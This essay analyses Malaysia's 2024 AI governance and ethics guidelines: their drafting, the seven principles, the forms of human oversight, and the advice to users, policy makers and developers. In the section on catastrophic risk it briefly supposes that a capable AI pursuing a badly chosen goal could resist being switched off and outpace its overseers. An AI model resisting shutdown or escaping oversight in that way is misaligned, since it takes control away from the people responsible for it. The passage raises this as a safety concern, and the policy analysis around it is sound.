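# Malaysia's National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (2024)

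## Where the guidelines came from and how they were drafted

The National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics (AIGE) give voluntary guidance on how people and organisations in Malaysia should develop, supply, govern and use artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MOSTI) launched them on 20 September 2024. They are based on seven principles. The first is fairness, followed by reliability, safety and control; privacy and security; inclusiveness; transparency; and accountability. The last is the pursuit of human benefit and happiness.

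MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics* is about 140 pages long and looks more like a slide deck than a policy paper. In the copy held by Universiti Pendidikan Sultan Idris, a Malaysian public university, the bookmarks run from "Slide Number 1" to "Slide Number 139". The text is set in boxes and columns, interspersed with stock illustrations and full-page quotations from Stephen Hawking and others.

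The guidelines have five sections. Section 1 sets out the aims. Section 2 introduces AI and its ethical problems and gives the main definitions of the seven principles. It also covers earlier international declarations and the Rukun Negara, the five National Principles that Malaysia proclaimed in 1970. MOSTI describes both sections as general knowledge.

The main guidance is in Section 3, which fills half the document and has three Parts. Part A (nine pages) is for end users, meaning any person or organisation that uses an AI product, knowingly or not. Part B (26 pages) is for policy makers, a term MOSTI uses broadly to include companies and trade associations that set rules for their own supply chains. Part C (33 pages) is for "sector players", meaning developers, designers, technology providers and suppliers. A single firm may belong to all three groups. Each Part restates the seven principles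 for its readers and then covers what they can do. Section 4 compares the guidelines with seven foreign and international texts, Section 5 concludes, and the appendices contain lists of laws and standards and a sample code of ethics.

### The Roadmap and the perception study

The guidelines grew out of the Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025, a strategy for bringing AI into different sectors of the economy, which MOSTI launched in August 2022. The seven principles first appeared in the Roadmap, and MOSTI presents them as Malaysia's response to the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted in November 2021. To carry out the Roadmap, MOSTI started two action plans, one to write national guidelines on AI governance and ethics and another to make responsible AI part of institutions' routine work. The National AI Office's *Practical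 Guide*, a later government handbook for organisations, also describes the AIGE as an initiative under the Roadmap.

Before that, in a 2021 *Malayan Law Journal* article, the legal scholars Jaspal Kaur Sadhu Singh and Darmain Segaran had called an ethical framework for AI a "much-needed governance tool" for Malaysia. MOSTI cites the article in Part B of the guidelines and thanks Sadhu Singh, among others, at the end.

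As a further reason for acting, MOSTI cites a study of stakeholders' views on AI, conducted in 2021 and 2022, but does not say who ran it. MOSTI lists four results, each with the step the government took in response.

| Item in the study | Disagreed | Government response listed by MOSTI |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications and systems are secure | 84% | Introduce and implement the seven principles |
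| Transparency safeguards that protect the privacy of users and consumers | 84% | Introduce and implement the seven principles |
| Study, review and update AI policies and regulations to speed up AI development | 92% | Prepare guidelines, expected in March 2024 |
| A dedicated task force or committee to plan, implement and manage AI initiatives | 87% | Establish an AI governance structure |

These numbers are lopsided, but it is hard to know how much can be concluded from them. The note on the sample reads "250 government staff, industry and associations totalling of 800 respondents". That could mean 800 people, including 250 officials, or 250 officials plus 800 people from industry and associations, for a total of 1,050. All of them were in the Klang Valley, the urban region around Kuala Lumpur. MOSTI does not explain how the respondents were chosen, or whether officials and companies answered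 differently.

The wording of the items is a second difficulty. Someone who disagreed with the statement "AI applications/systems are secured" doubted that AI is secure. But the items on regulation and on a task force are phrases rather than statements, so someone who disagreed may have meant either that no such review or committee existed or that Malaysia did not need one. MOSTI evidently takes the first meaning, since it lists a remedy beside each result. This reading is more likely, because it would be odd for nine in ten officials and business people to oppose any update of AI policy.

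Even on that reading, the study supports less than MOSTI concludes from it. On the next page the ministry writes that "many people were worried about the safety of AI technology", but only one of the four items is about whether AI is secure. The respondents also came from offices in the country's richest urban area, a narrow base for a document with the motto "AI for Malaysia, AI for All". The study ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so it is little evidence of what Malaysians thought of generative AI. If the figures are sound, it does show that people who dealt with AI policy professionally thought the government had no proper system for handling it, which is a fair argument for writing guidelines.

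### Drafting and consultation

Little about the drafting is public, and most of it comes from remarks by the science minister, Chang Lih Kang. In a post on X, reported by International Business Times, he wrote that his ministry, MOSTI, was developing a code of ethics and AI governance with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia (UTM), a public university, along with government agencies, other universities and industry. The code was due to be completed in 2024. Later, when the text was in its final stage, he told reporters at a German-Malaysian business forum that the ministry had been working on it "since last year", according to a report from the national news agency Bernama carried by TechNode Global. He probably said this in 2024, which would mean the work was under way in 2023.

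MOSTI originally planned to launch the guidelines in March 2024 but launched them six months later, and it has not explained the delay. The page on the perception study still describes them as "expected to be launched in March 2024". Part B mentions that the government gazetted the Cyber Security Act on 26 June 2024, so the drafters were still adding facts that summer, apparently without rechecking the pages written earlier.

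MOSTI published a draft for public comment at some point before the launch, according to *Malaysia publishes draft guidelines for AI governance and ethics*, an undated notice from the regulatory news service MLex. Neither the draft, the dates of the comment period, nor any of the submissions appear to be publicly available, so readers cannot compare the draft with the final text to see what the consultation changed.

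In Part B, MOSTI adds that it drew its findings on the obstacles to AI governance from "Town Hall, interview and survey". The obstacles are low awareness of AI ethics, shortages of funding and trained staff, unsettled questions about who owns and shares data, and weak institutional support. MOSTI does not say how many town halls it held, where it held them, or who came. It also does not make clear whether this survey is the perception study of 2021-2022 or another one.

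The acknowledgements page, which lists 48 names, is the best guide to who took part. Six are from UTM, which fits the minister's description of the university as the ministry's main partner. About fifteen public bodies follow, including the Attorney General's Chambers, the Department of Personal Data Protection, the National Cyber Security Agency, the communications regulator and the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission. In his foreword, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof also thanks a working committee of the National Blockchain and Artificial Intelligence Committee.

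Businesses are well represented in the acknowledgements. The companies listed include Microsoft, Intel and Salesforce, an American firm that sells customer-management software to other businesses. Three industry associations are also listed: PIKOM (the Malaysian technology association), the Asia Internet Coalition (which represents large internet companies) and the US-ASEAN Business Council (which represents American firms in Southeast Asia). Part C illustrates the principles with case studies of WISE AI, the oil company PETRONAS, Anhsin Technology and the telecoms firm TIME dotCom, and people from all four appear in the acknowledgements. Part B showcases a Microsoft toolkit. This is not necessarily improper. A case study requires the company's help, and MOSTI may be thanking these firms for that, since the page does not distinguish drafters from reviewers or suppliers of examples. Still,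 the case studies are best read as the companies' own descriptions of themselves.

The list includes few civil-society groups. The Federation of Malaysian Consumers Associations (FOMCA) is the only consumer body, and the Khazanah Research Institute, a think tank, sent a researcher. The list has no trade union, human rights organisation or group representing disabled people or ethnic minorities, although the guidelines discuss job losses, discrimination and vulnerable groups at several points. Such groups may have attended the town halls or sent in comments, but nobody outside the ministry can tell without the submissions. Participation was still a concern in 2025, when Sinar Project's *Leading Regional AI Governance*, a civil-society report on Malaysian AI policy, made "Embedding Multistakeholder Participation" one of its four priorities.

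### The launch and the promise of revision

Fadillah launched the guidelines in Putrajaya. In its statement that day, MOSTI (2024) gave the same five objectives as the guidelines: to support the Roadmap, to make the seven principles easier to implement, to build trust in AI, to manage its risks, and to get the most from it for productivity, growth and competitiveness. The Roadmap then had about fifteen months left to run.

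The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) approved its own guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024. At the launch of the AIGE, digital minister Gobind Singh Deo said they were in line with the ASEAN guide and would help Malaysia in its role as ASEAN's chair in 2025, according to The Star's *AIGE to serve as initial reference for industries, AI players* (2024).

MOSTI calls the guidelines a "living document". Section 1 provides for regular reviews and updates, because the technology keeps changing, and for versions in both Malay and English. According to Section 2, the government was studying generative AI, including the question of intellectual property, and would put the results into "the next version of the AIGE". That leaves a sizeable gap in a text from 2024. Section 5 describes a feedback platform through which stakeholders could suggest improvements. MOSTI does not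 give a date or interval for the first review, or name the office that would carry it out.

In its launch statement, MOSTI says that because the AIGE are a living document, it welcomes guidelines tailored to particular sectors and industries, which it considers the best way to monitor AI. This suggests that others would do much of the updating. Responsibility within the government was also shifting. According to the International Science Council's case study of Malaysia (2025), the new Ministry of Digital dates from 2024, and the National AI Office sits under that ministry, not MOSTI.

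### Reviewers' comments in the published text

The submissions are missing, but parts of them seem to have survived in the guidelines. Page 25 opens with a paragraph on responsible AI, but the next paragraph is a complaint that the principles vary in meaning from section to section. It includes "a suggested revision", which is to explain each principle once, in detail, and refer back to that explanation elsewhere. On page 26, the definitions of the first three principles are followed by a sentence that seems to be addressed to the ministry: "We would appreciate the clarification on how these additional values will be integrated". The values are probably those of the Rukun Negara and the Federal Constitution, which MOSTI discusses a few pages earlier. The suggested revision then appears again at greater length, with a link to the UNESCO Recommendation as a model for the wording.

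In the comment on page 26, one sentence breaks off at "This may lead to" and runs into the proposal for a revision. The rest of the sentence, "lack of clarity on the fundamental nature of the principles", appears several lines below. Someone seems to have pasted one passage into the middle of another by accident. Page 25 reads like a tidied summary of the same comment.

The rest of page 25 is about accountability, and its source is easier to guess because it names Salesforce. It includes a request for MOSTI to define AI model "owners" and "actors", and what counts as success or failure. An example follows, in which a firm builds a model responsibly for a business customer, who feeds it biased data and gets bad results. According to the passage, Salesforce is a data processor, a company that handles data on its customers' behalf, so it may neither control that data nor know how customers use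 it in AI systems. The conclusion is that each party in the supply chain should have obligations in proportion to the risk and to its own role and control.

These are most likely comments from the consultation, with the accountability passage coming from Salesforce or an association that speaks for it. This is an inference, because MOSTI does not identify the author. The drafters of a national guideline would have little reason to name one American company twice as their example of a firm with limited responsibility, and the neighbouring paragraph is plainly addressed to the drafters. It is therefore less likely that they found the argument persuasive and adopted it.

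Similar fragments were left in elsewhere, and not all of them came from industry. In Part A, a list of consumer rights begins "Strongly advocates the following consumer rights". The verb has no subject, though FOMCA would be an obvious one. In Part B, the advice on implementing the principle of privacy and security ends with the remark that the principle "should not be enacted under Responsible AI", which sounds like an objection to that advice. A few pages later, the text includes the opinion that separate guidelines would serve government, industry and the public better.

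A later round of editing also missed the comments on pages 25 and 26. A second copy of MOSTI's *The National Guidelines on AI Governance & Ethics*, in the repository of Canterbury Christ Church University in England, where Sadhu Singh works, has the same content in better English. The editor corrected the spelling of the prime minister's name, changed "will may be amended" to "will be amended", and replaced one name in the acknowledgements. The broken sentence now reads "This may lead to a suggested revision is that", so somebody edited that line and took it for ordinary prose. The Canterbury copy also includes the Appendix 9 that Part C refers to, which is missing from the other copy, but it repeats Appendix 7. In both copies the page numbers jump from 124 to 133. In an announcement carried by the news site Malaysiakini, MOSTI directs readers to a version on its own website, which may differ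 from the two university copies.

This lapse is embarrassing for a document that asks others to keep careful records and assign clear responsibility, but it is also the only public evidence of what reviewers wanted. At least one reviewer, probably from industry, wanted liability to follow control over data, so that a supplier would not be liable for a customer's misuse. MOSTI printed the argument but did not act on it. Its definition of accountability, two pages later, still covers developers, model owners and "AI actors" together, without dividing responsibility among them. MOSTI also did not act on the request for a single explanation of each principle. After the definitions on pages 26 and 27, each of the three Parts gives a different set.

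## What the seven principles say

MOSTI gives its main definitions of the seven principles in Section 2.7.3. The definitions mix firm demands ("must") with advice ("should", "are encouraged"), although the whole text is voluntary. MOSTI's *Malaysia National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2021-2025* (2021) contains an older, shorter set that is worded more clearly in several places.

### The definitions

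Under fairness, developers must design AI to avoid bias or discrimination against its "target users". MOSTI also rejects "one-size-fits-all" design and says a system should address as many factors as possible, such as age, gender, religion and ethnicity, so that everyone has equitable access and can take part. The phrase "target users" is a problem because when a bank uses AI to score loan applications, the bank is the user, but the applicant is the one who may suffer discrimination. The Roadmap version did cover the applicant. It said that AI that advises on medical treatment, loans or jobs should make the same recommendation to people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications, which developers could test. In the newer version, MOSTI wants developers to address differences between people but does not explain how, and a careless reader could take this as advice to use ethnicity in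 credit scoring.

The second principle (reliability, safety and control) has the most technical detail. Developers must test a system "robustly" and make it fail-safe by default, which in engineering means that a breakdown leaves it in a safe state, as when a lift's brakes clamp on in a power cut. The system should work consistently in normal and unexpected conditions, and respond quickly enough to limit any harm. Autonomous systems need safeguards that leave humans with ultimate control, especially in vehicles, in military applications and wherever lives are at stake. MOSTI is less clear about who does the testing. It first requires testing, then only encourages "developers and end-users" to carry out tests, certification and risk assessments, though an end user who does not know that a product contains AI could hardly certify it.

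Under the privacy and security principle, developers should obtain consent "where necessary" before they use or disclose personal data to build or run AI. The definition does not explain when consent is necessary. It may mean where the Personal Data Protection Act 2010 requires it, but a developer who trains a model on photographs copied from the web cannot tell from this wording whether they need consent. Developers must also protect data throughout the system's life, and nobody may unlawfully use information collected from users or use it to discriminate against them. The system should resist intruders. MOSTI asks for security by design and privacy by design, meaning that developers plan the protections from the start, for example by collecting only the data the system needs.

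The inclusiveness principle says that everyone should have access to AI, regardless of what MOSTI calls "social clefts". It also says that AI should meet national needs in compliance with the Federal Constitution and the Rukun Negara, neither of which appears in the other six definitions. It gives three ways to achieve inclusiveness: inclusive development techniques, tools suited to the specific needs of vulnerable groups, and diversity among the people who develop AI and make decisions about it. The definition does not identify the vulnerable groups. In the Roadmap, MOSTI had named people with physical or cognitive disabilities and other minorities, and hoped that AI would open up education, jobs and public services to them. Without such examples, it is unclear whether "inclusive development techniques" would include steps such as testing an app with blind users.

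Transparency means that people can get an explanation of both a system's technical processes and the human decisions around it. MOSTI lists five elements:

1. disclosure that an AI system is part of a decision
2. its intended purpose
3. its training data, including historical and social biases in the data and how the developer checked their quality
4. how the operator maintains and assesses the system
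5. the ability to challenge its decisions.

The fifth is a right rather than a disclosure, and is probably the most useful to someone a system has turned down. However, the principle applies "mainly" where AI is part of a decision-making process. Image generators and chatbots often make no decision about anyone, so a firm could reasonably conclude that it need not label a deepfake. This is odd, because earlier in Section 2 MOSTI warns that generative AI has increased the risk of spreading lies.

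Under the accountability principle, "the developers, owners of AI models, and AI actors" answer for the success or failure of an AI system. They must keep it working properly and in compliance with "AI Acts, governances, and ethical principles", though Malaysia had no AI Act at the time. When designing the system, they should consider its purpose, the capability of the technology, its quality and reliability, and any "sensitive users". MOSTI does not define the three responsible parties, and they overlap, since developers and owners are presumably AI actors too. If a hospital buys a diagnostic tool, adjusts it and then misses a tumour, the developer, the hospital and the doctor could each blame the others. In August 2025 the digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, told parliament that under the forthcoming National AI Action Plan all AI models would be auditable and it would be clear who was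 responsible for misuse or breaches, Malay Mail (2025) reported.

The last principle, the pursuit of human benefit and happiness, is the broadest. Under it, AI should respect human-centred values, improve the quality of life and increase human happiness, and nobody should use it "for malicious purposes in making decisions". This gives developers little guidance, because MOSTI offers no way to weigh one person's happiness against another's, or pleasure now against welfare later. The maker of an addictive video app could claim to comply because people enjoy it.

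### Three forms of human oversight

The definition of human benefit also contains the guidelines' most practical account of oversight, which would fit better under reliability, safety and control. MOSTI describes three forms of oversight, and a bank that uses AI to assess loans can illustrate them.

- **Human in the loop:** a person can intervene in every decision cycle. A loan officer reviews each recommendation before the bank acts on it.
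- **Human on the loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor it in operation. The bank's staff help set the criteria and then watch the approval figures for signs of trouble.
- **Human in command:** people oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. The bank's managers decide whether AI should assess loans at all, and for which customers.

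MOSTI offers these as examples and does not match them to levels of risk. The choice matters because a bank can have someone check every mortgage, but nobody can check every card payment that a fraud detector screens, and in a self-driving car a human may have under a second to react. Oversight has since become a higher priority for the government. According to Malay Mail, it is one of only three core principles in the Action Plan.

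### How the list compares with others

In Section 4, MOSTI compares its principles with lists from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), UNESCO and the European Commission, among others. The table below pairs each Malaysian principle with its nearest equivalents, based on the names MOSTI gives them. Some pairings are loose.

| Malaysia | OECD (2019) | UNESCO (2021) | European Commission (2019) |
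|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Human-centred values and fairness | Fairness and non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| Reliability, safety and control | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security | Technical robustness and safety |
| Privacy and security | No separate principle | Right to privacy, and data protection | Privacy and data governance |
| Inclusiveness | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | No separate principle | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
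| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Accountability |
| Human benefit and happiness | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Human oversight and determination | Human agency and oversight; societal well-being |
| No equivalent | Sustainable development | Proportionality and do no harm; sustainability; awareness and literacy; multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | Environmental well-being |

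The most obvious omission from the seven principles is the environment, which all three of the other lists include in some form. MOSTI discusses the energy use and carbon footprint of data centres, but on a separate page about sustainability in Part B. A developer could therefore work through all seven principles and train a very large model without considering how much electricity it used.

Human rights are also missing, which is more surprising because MOSTI calls human rights and dignity the cornerstone of the UNESCO Recommendation. The word "rights" does not appear in any of the seven definitions. The principles also have no equivalent of UNESCO's proportionality principle, under which an organisation should first ask whether AI is a suitable means to a legitimate end. Human command comes closest, since it includes deciding when to use a system. Malaysia adds happiness as a goal. The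 OECD and the Commission include the similar idea of well-being, but neither they nor UNESCO name happiness.

MOSTI does not point out any of these gaps. Its comparison has the same entry under "Similarity" for all seven texts it examines, and no row for what the Malaysian list lacks.

The closest match is Microsoft's list of six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft says it adopted them in 2018, three years before the date on the Roadmap. The first six Malaysian principles have the same names in the same order, except that Malaysia adds "control" to the second. Some of the explanations are also similar. Microsoft's training material illustrates fairness with medical treatment, loan applications and employment, where people with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications should get consistent recommendations.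 The Roadmap uses the same three examples and the same grounds of comparison.

The overlap does not prove that Malaysia took its list from Microsoft, because the training page may be newer than the Roadmap, both texts may draw on an earlier one, and several of the terms are widely used. MOSTI describes the principles as aligned with those of UNESCO, the OECD, the European Commission "and others", without naming Microsoft. But the ministry knew of the company's work, since it mentions Microsoft's Responsible AI programme in the Roadmap as an example from Malaysian industry. A firm that already follows Microsoft's principles will find little new in the first six of Malaysia's.

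### The Rukun Negara, the Constitution and Islam

If the seven principles are largely international, the national element must come from how Malaysia interprets them. At the launch, Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof said that people should apply the guidelines in line with the Rukun Negara (National Principles), according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia launches national guidlines on AI governance, ethnics*. MOSTI also connects the National Principles to AI.

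| National Principle | Paired with | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in God | Fairness | No algorithmic bias based on religious belief; room for diverse religious perspectives |
| Loyalty to King and Country | Transparency | Open decision-making; AI that safeguards national security and the public interest |
| Supremacy of the Constitution; Rule of Law | No single principle | Legal compliance, inclusivity, and human control to prevent violations of constitutional rights |
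| Courtesy and Morality | Human dignity | Respect for privacy; use of AI to address social problems |

Some of these pairings are strained. Human dignity is not one of the seven principles, and loyalty to the King has no obvious connection with explaining an algorithm. The second row also contains a conflict, since a government may cite national security as a reason not to disclose how a system works. MOSTI does not say which should take priority.

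MOSTI writes in Part B that every aspect of the seven principles, including their definitions, must agree with the Constitution, which prevails in any conflict. This requirement adds nothing legally, because Article 4(1) already makes the Constitution the supreme law and a voluntary guideline could not override it.

Another page presents an Islamic perspective, in which humans are God's stewards (*khalifah*) on earth and are responsible for using its resources ethically. According to this page, Islam accepts technological progress, including AI, within ethical limits. Humans should keep authority over AI, which should promote social justice and enhance human abilities, not replace them. MOSTI attributes some of these views to "Muslim participants" without identifying them, and cites no scripture, scholar or religious ruling. No other faith has its own page, although the guidelines call for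 diverse religious perspectives.

Under the seven principles, a company that builds software to screen job applicants should already avoid religious bias, protect applicants' data and keep humans in control. The Rukun Negara and the Islamic perspective mostly repeat these points. The only real addition is stewardship of resources, which gives a Muslim developer a further reason to limit waste and energy use, though MOSTI does not make this a requirement.

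The guidelines do not discuss ethnic quotas, where the Constitution could change how the fairness principle applies. Article 8 forbids discrimination on grounds such as race and religion except where the Constitution expressly authorises it, and Article 153 protects the special position of Malays and the natives of Sabah and Sarawak, including through reserved scholarships and places in the public service. If a public agency commissioned software to rank scholarship applicants, a developer following the fairness principle alone would treat any effect of ethnicity as bias to remove. But the agency may have to apply a quota, and the Constitution prevails over the guidelines. Developers of such systems need guidance on this point, which the phrase "spirit of equality and non-discrimination" does not provide.

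The Rukun Negara might also have been relevant to what chatbots generate about religion or the monarchy, both sensitive subjects in Malaysia, but MOSTI does not discuss this. As written, the national readings explain why Malaysians might accept the seven principles as their own. This may help with public support, but the readings add no new tasks for most developers.

### Definitions still to come

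MOSTI acknowledges that its definitions are unfinished. In Section 2.7.1, it writes that operational definitions "will be developed as the nation progresses" in adopting AI. In Part B, it adds that terms such as "fair", "transparent" and "in pursuit of happiness" still need definitions, which must be compared with those in existing Acts. It sets no date for this work and assigns it to nobody. Until the terms are defined, each group of stakeholders may interpret the principles to suit its own sector.

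An operational definition turns a principle into something people can check. Fairness, for example, might mean that a hiring tool shortlists men and women at similar rates, or that it makes mistakes about them at similar rates. The same tool can meet one definition and fail the other, so somebody has to choose which one to use.

MOSTI wants audits, certification and an index of how well a system follows the principles, but none of these works without an agreed standard. For now, a company can declare its product fair by its own interpretation, and a critic with a different one cannot show that it is wrong. There is still a case for waiting to set a standard, because a hospital and a bank need different tests and a definition fixed in 2024 might have aged badly. The meanings also shift within the guidelines, as reviewers complained, and the numbering is inconsistent. Transparency is "the seventh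 principle" in Section 2.7.1 but fifth in the definitions.

People outside the ministry also use the list loosely. *Malaysia's Advancing AI Governance* (2026), a National University of Singapore report on a roundtable, describes the Malaysian approach as emphasising fairness, accountability, inclusivity and adaptability, although adaptability is not one of the seven principles.

### Catastrophic risk

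Just before the definitions, under the heading "Alleged Catastrophic Dangers", MOSTI considers whether AI could threaten human existence. It argues mainly that words such as "learning", "training" and "intelligence" are metaphors when people apply them to machines, based on a resemblance like that between the "foot" of a mountain and a real foot. It says that people who forget this, and who assume without evidence that machines will turn hostile and compete with humans for mastery of the world, naturally find superintelligence frightening. MOSTI accepts that AI has real dangers but warns against inventing others.

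This is a fair caution against reading human motives into software, but it does not answer the main worry about catastrophic risk, which does not depend on machines being hostile or thinking as humans do. Whether its "intelligence" is literal or metaphorical, a very capable system that pursues a badly chosen goal could do great damage, and could resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching the goal.

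The dismissal is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the document. In Section 2.1, MOSTI expects artificial general intelligence, meaning machines that can perform many different tasks as humans do, "in the near future". It attributes the warnings of catastrophe to "the internet", but twenty pages later it prints a full-page quotation from Stephen Hawking, who warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". MOSTI also promises three subsections in this discussion, on catastrophic dangers, on machines and technologies in general, and on dangers associated with AI, but includes only the first.

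None of this strictly contradicts the demand for ultimate human control. An autonomous weapon or a car with faulty software can kill people without any ill will, so even someone who thinks existential risk is a fantasy has good reasons to insist on control. However, all three forms of oversight rely on the human in charge being able to understand what a system is doing and stop it in time. That is plausible for a loan-scoring tool, but it is an open question for the more general systems MOSTI expects, if they are more capable than their overseers. MOSTI attributes the danger to a confusion about words and does not address this question.

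## What users, policy makers and developers are asked to do

Section 3 advises each of the three groups separately. In its introduction, MOSTI refers to a "clear shared responsibility framework" that sets out who does what, but the three Parts contain no such framework. They list tasks for each group, with little to connect the lists. The grouping is also unclear, because MOSTI writes on the same page that the three groups may overlap and may not cover everyone, but also that they "can be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive".

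### Part A: end users

In Part A, MOSTI explains the seven principles through everyday examples. Reliability includes robots that deliver food in restaurants. Inclusiveness includes rice farmers in the state of Kedah, who may have little interest in AI but could use it to choose seeds that suit their soil. The ministry then sets out nine consumer protection principles:

- Everyone must respect consumer rights in AI products and services at all times.
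- Consumers should know when an algorithm uses their personal information to make an offer or a decision, or reports it to third parties.
- They can object and get an explanation.
- They can have their personal data deleted (the "right to be forgotten").
- They can deal with a human instead of AI.
- They can get redress and compensation for any damage.
- They can seek collective redress, which means going to court as a group.
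- They can complain to a supervisory authority or take legal action.
- Developers and deployers of AI must set up systems that make these rights available.

The consumer rights are among the most specific parts of the guidelines, and they place no duties on consumers. Companies would have to give explanations, delete data and pay compensation, and courts would have to hear group claims. The guidelines are voluntary and cannot create a right to sue, so several of these principles depend on whether Malaysian law already provides for them.

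The wording is also very broad. MOSTI does not say what consumers can object to. *Insight into Malaysia's Newly Launched AI Governance & Ethics Guidelines*, a summary by the law firm LHAG, describes a right to object to the use of data without consent, but it could equally be a right to object to a decision. The right to a human has no exceptions, even for tasks such as spam filtering, where nobody needs one. A quotation beside the list gives a more practical version, in which consumers can ask for a human when an automated complaints system makes a mistake.

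Eight policy proposals follow, mostly about generative AI. Companies would have to disclose immediately when AI generates content, obtain explicit consent before training models on users' data, and accept liability for harmful output. They go further than the seven principles, which apply transparency mainly to decisions and require consent only "where necessary". But the proposals are suggestions for changing the law, which ordinary users cannot act on, so they would fit better in Part B.

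The guidelines give users eight dos and eight don'ts. Some of the advice is sensible, such as protecting personal data, checking sources and not relying solely on AI. However, five of the eight dos are to explore AI, improve AI skills, stay up to date, accept AI's benefits and invest in it. These are poorly suited to people who have not chosen to use AI, such as a pensioner whose bank has replaced its telephone line with a chatbot.

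The list probably began as advice for businesses. Five of the don'ts have the same headings as a list for companies in Part C, with small changes to the text below them. For example, advice to check that AI adds value to a company's "operations" becomes advice to check that it adds value to a user's "wellbeing and happiness". Users are even asked to comply with the laws on AI "in your industry". Part A does not explain how to recognise a deepfake, what information not to give a chatbot, or where to send a complaint, all of which would be more useful to the public.

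### Part B: policy makers

MOSTI counts PETRONAS, the telecoms firm Celcom, PIKOM and the manufacturers' federation as policy makers, alongside government agencies. This makes sense because a large buyer can impose conditions on its suppliers long before parliament passes a law.

Much of the advice, though, assumes the powers of a state. Policy makers should strengthen data protection laws, enforce rules on transparency and establish a legal framework for accountability. PIKOM can do none of these. A company will get more from the section on building an AI governance system, which has five parts:

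- **Law:** make sure the system complies with existing legislation.
- **Standards:** turn the seven principles into standards that suit the policy.
- **Coordination:** define everyone's role, including who answers for ethics, compliance and oversight.
- **Control:** use audits and reviews to find legal or ethical problems.
- **Monitoring:** track the system's performance and effects throughout its life.

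Coordination is the most important of these requests because the main definition of accountability does not divide responsibility. The ministry in effect leaves each policy maker to divide it. A company that runs its own supply chain can do so by contract, but it has no model division of duties to start from.

### Risk tiers from the European Union

MOSTI supports a risk-based approach, in which the rules become stricter as the possible harm increases. The ministry illustrates this by reproducing a classification from the European Union's AI Act.

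| Tier | Examples given | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Manipulating people's behaviour; social scoring; real-time remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition | Prohibit |
| High risk | AI in products or components; biometrics, critical infrastructure and border control | Regulate heavily |
| Minimal and low risk | AI that users interact with; systems that generate or alter images, audio or video | Tell users that it is AI |
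| Unregulated, low risk | Games; spam filters; AI that can interact with humans, understand emotions and recognise faces | None |

Facial recognition therefore falls into both the prohibited and the unregulated tiers, and as a form of biometrics it is arguably high-risk too. This is probably because the risk depends on the use. A camera that scans a crowd for suspects is much more dangerous than a phone that unlocks for its owner. But MOSTI does not make this distinction, so a police force and a phone maker could each choose the tier that suits them. Chatbots also appear in more than one tier. In one, their makers must tell users that they are dealing with AI, and in another, the makers have no obligations.

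The ministry took the tiers from a European Parliament web page dated 2023, although it mentions elsewhere that the Parliament voted on the Act in March 2024. It does not say whether Malaysian policy makers should adopt the tiers. An agency considering social scoring could not tell whether the ministry wanted to ban it or was only describing European law. Two pages earlier, MOSTI writes that "all AI technologies" should undergo performance measurement and evaluation, which would include the spam filters.

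### The checklist and the advisory body

Part B also has a sample checklist that policy makers can adapt. The fairness row is useful. It calls for audits of training data, regular checks for discrimination, and protection for whistleblowers. But the row for reliability, safety and control is identical to the row for privacy and security. Both cover cybersecurity requirements, regulators for critical infrastructure, and contingency plans in case someone compromises a system.

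The repeated text in the privacy and safety rows looks like a copying error, and it leaves out most of what the two principles cover. An agency could complete the privacy row without considering consent or how much personal data it collects, and the safety row without checking whether the AI gives correct answers. According to the caption, the checklist relates to cybersecurity, which explains the emphasis on security but not why the two rows match. In the last row, on human benefit and happiness, the first point is about the right level of human control, but the second calls for "an autonomous system to determine human rights and well being". This may be a drafting mistake, since few people would want a machine to decide what their rights are.

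MOSTI also proposes an independent advisory agency. It would advise ministers, write ethical guidelines, monitor compliance, help resolve incidents, support research and represent Malaysia abroad. It would be free from commercial and political interests and could "intervene when necessary". The ministry calls the agency essential but says a feasibility study must first establish what it would need.

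The proposal does not specify who would appoint the agency's members, who would pay for it, or what it could do to a company that ignored it. These details matter because an adviser has no obvious power to intervene. The agency would also advise on using AI to make Malaysia more competitive, which could conflict with its role as a watchdog, for example if a profitable product turned out to be unsafe.

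### Part C: building and running a system

Part C has the most practical advice. Developers should first collect representative data, label it accurately and protect any personal information. They should then choose a model, train it and test it on separate data, because a model that has memorised its training examples can do well on them but fail on new cases. After deployment, they should explain the system's limits to users and collect their feedback.

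Once people are using the system, developers should watch for bias and for data drift, which occurs when the world no longer resembles the training data. For example, a model that learned to predict loan defaults in years of economic growth may do badly in a recession. Developers should also retest the system whenever they update it, build an emergency shut-off, measure performance against ethical criteria, analyse risks, keep full records, and report to users, regulators and the public.

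This is a good outline, but the order is questionable. Risk analysis comes after deployment and the shut-off, when the developer may already have spent the budget and harmed somebody. In Part B, MOSTI more sensibly recommends managing risk at every stage. The outline also doesn't specify who can use the shut-off, or what replaces the system afterwards, which matters if, for example, a hospital switches off its diagnostic software while patients are waiting.

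The ministry then covers much of the same work again as a life cycle with four stages, and suggests tools and measures for each.

| Stage | Main tasks | Suggested measures |
|---|---|---|
| Design, data collection and algorithm development | Set objectives, gather data, build the model | Completeness and validity of data; accuracy |
| Testing and validation | Try the model on new data; find errors and discrimination | Accuracy; precision; recall |
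| Deployment and use | Connect the model to existing systems; run a pilot | Speed; uptime; response time |
| Operation and monitoring | Detect anomalies; assess effects | Accuracy; efficiency; robustness; fairness |

The guidelines list fairness as a measure only in the fourth stage, after the public has started to use the system. They call for discrimination tests in the second stage, but the measures listed there, such as precision, would not necessarily reveal discrimination. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct. If a bank's model predicts that 100 applicants will default and 80 would have done so, its precision is 80%, whether the 20 mistakes were spread evenly between men and women or all involved women.

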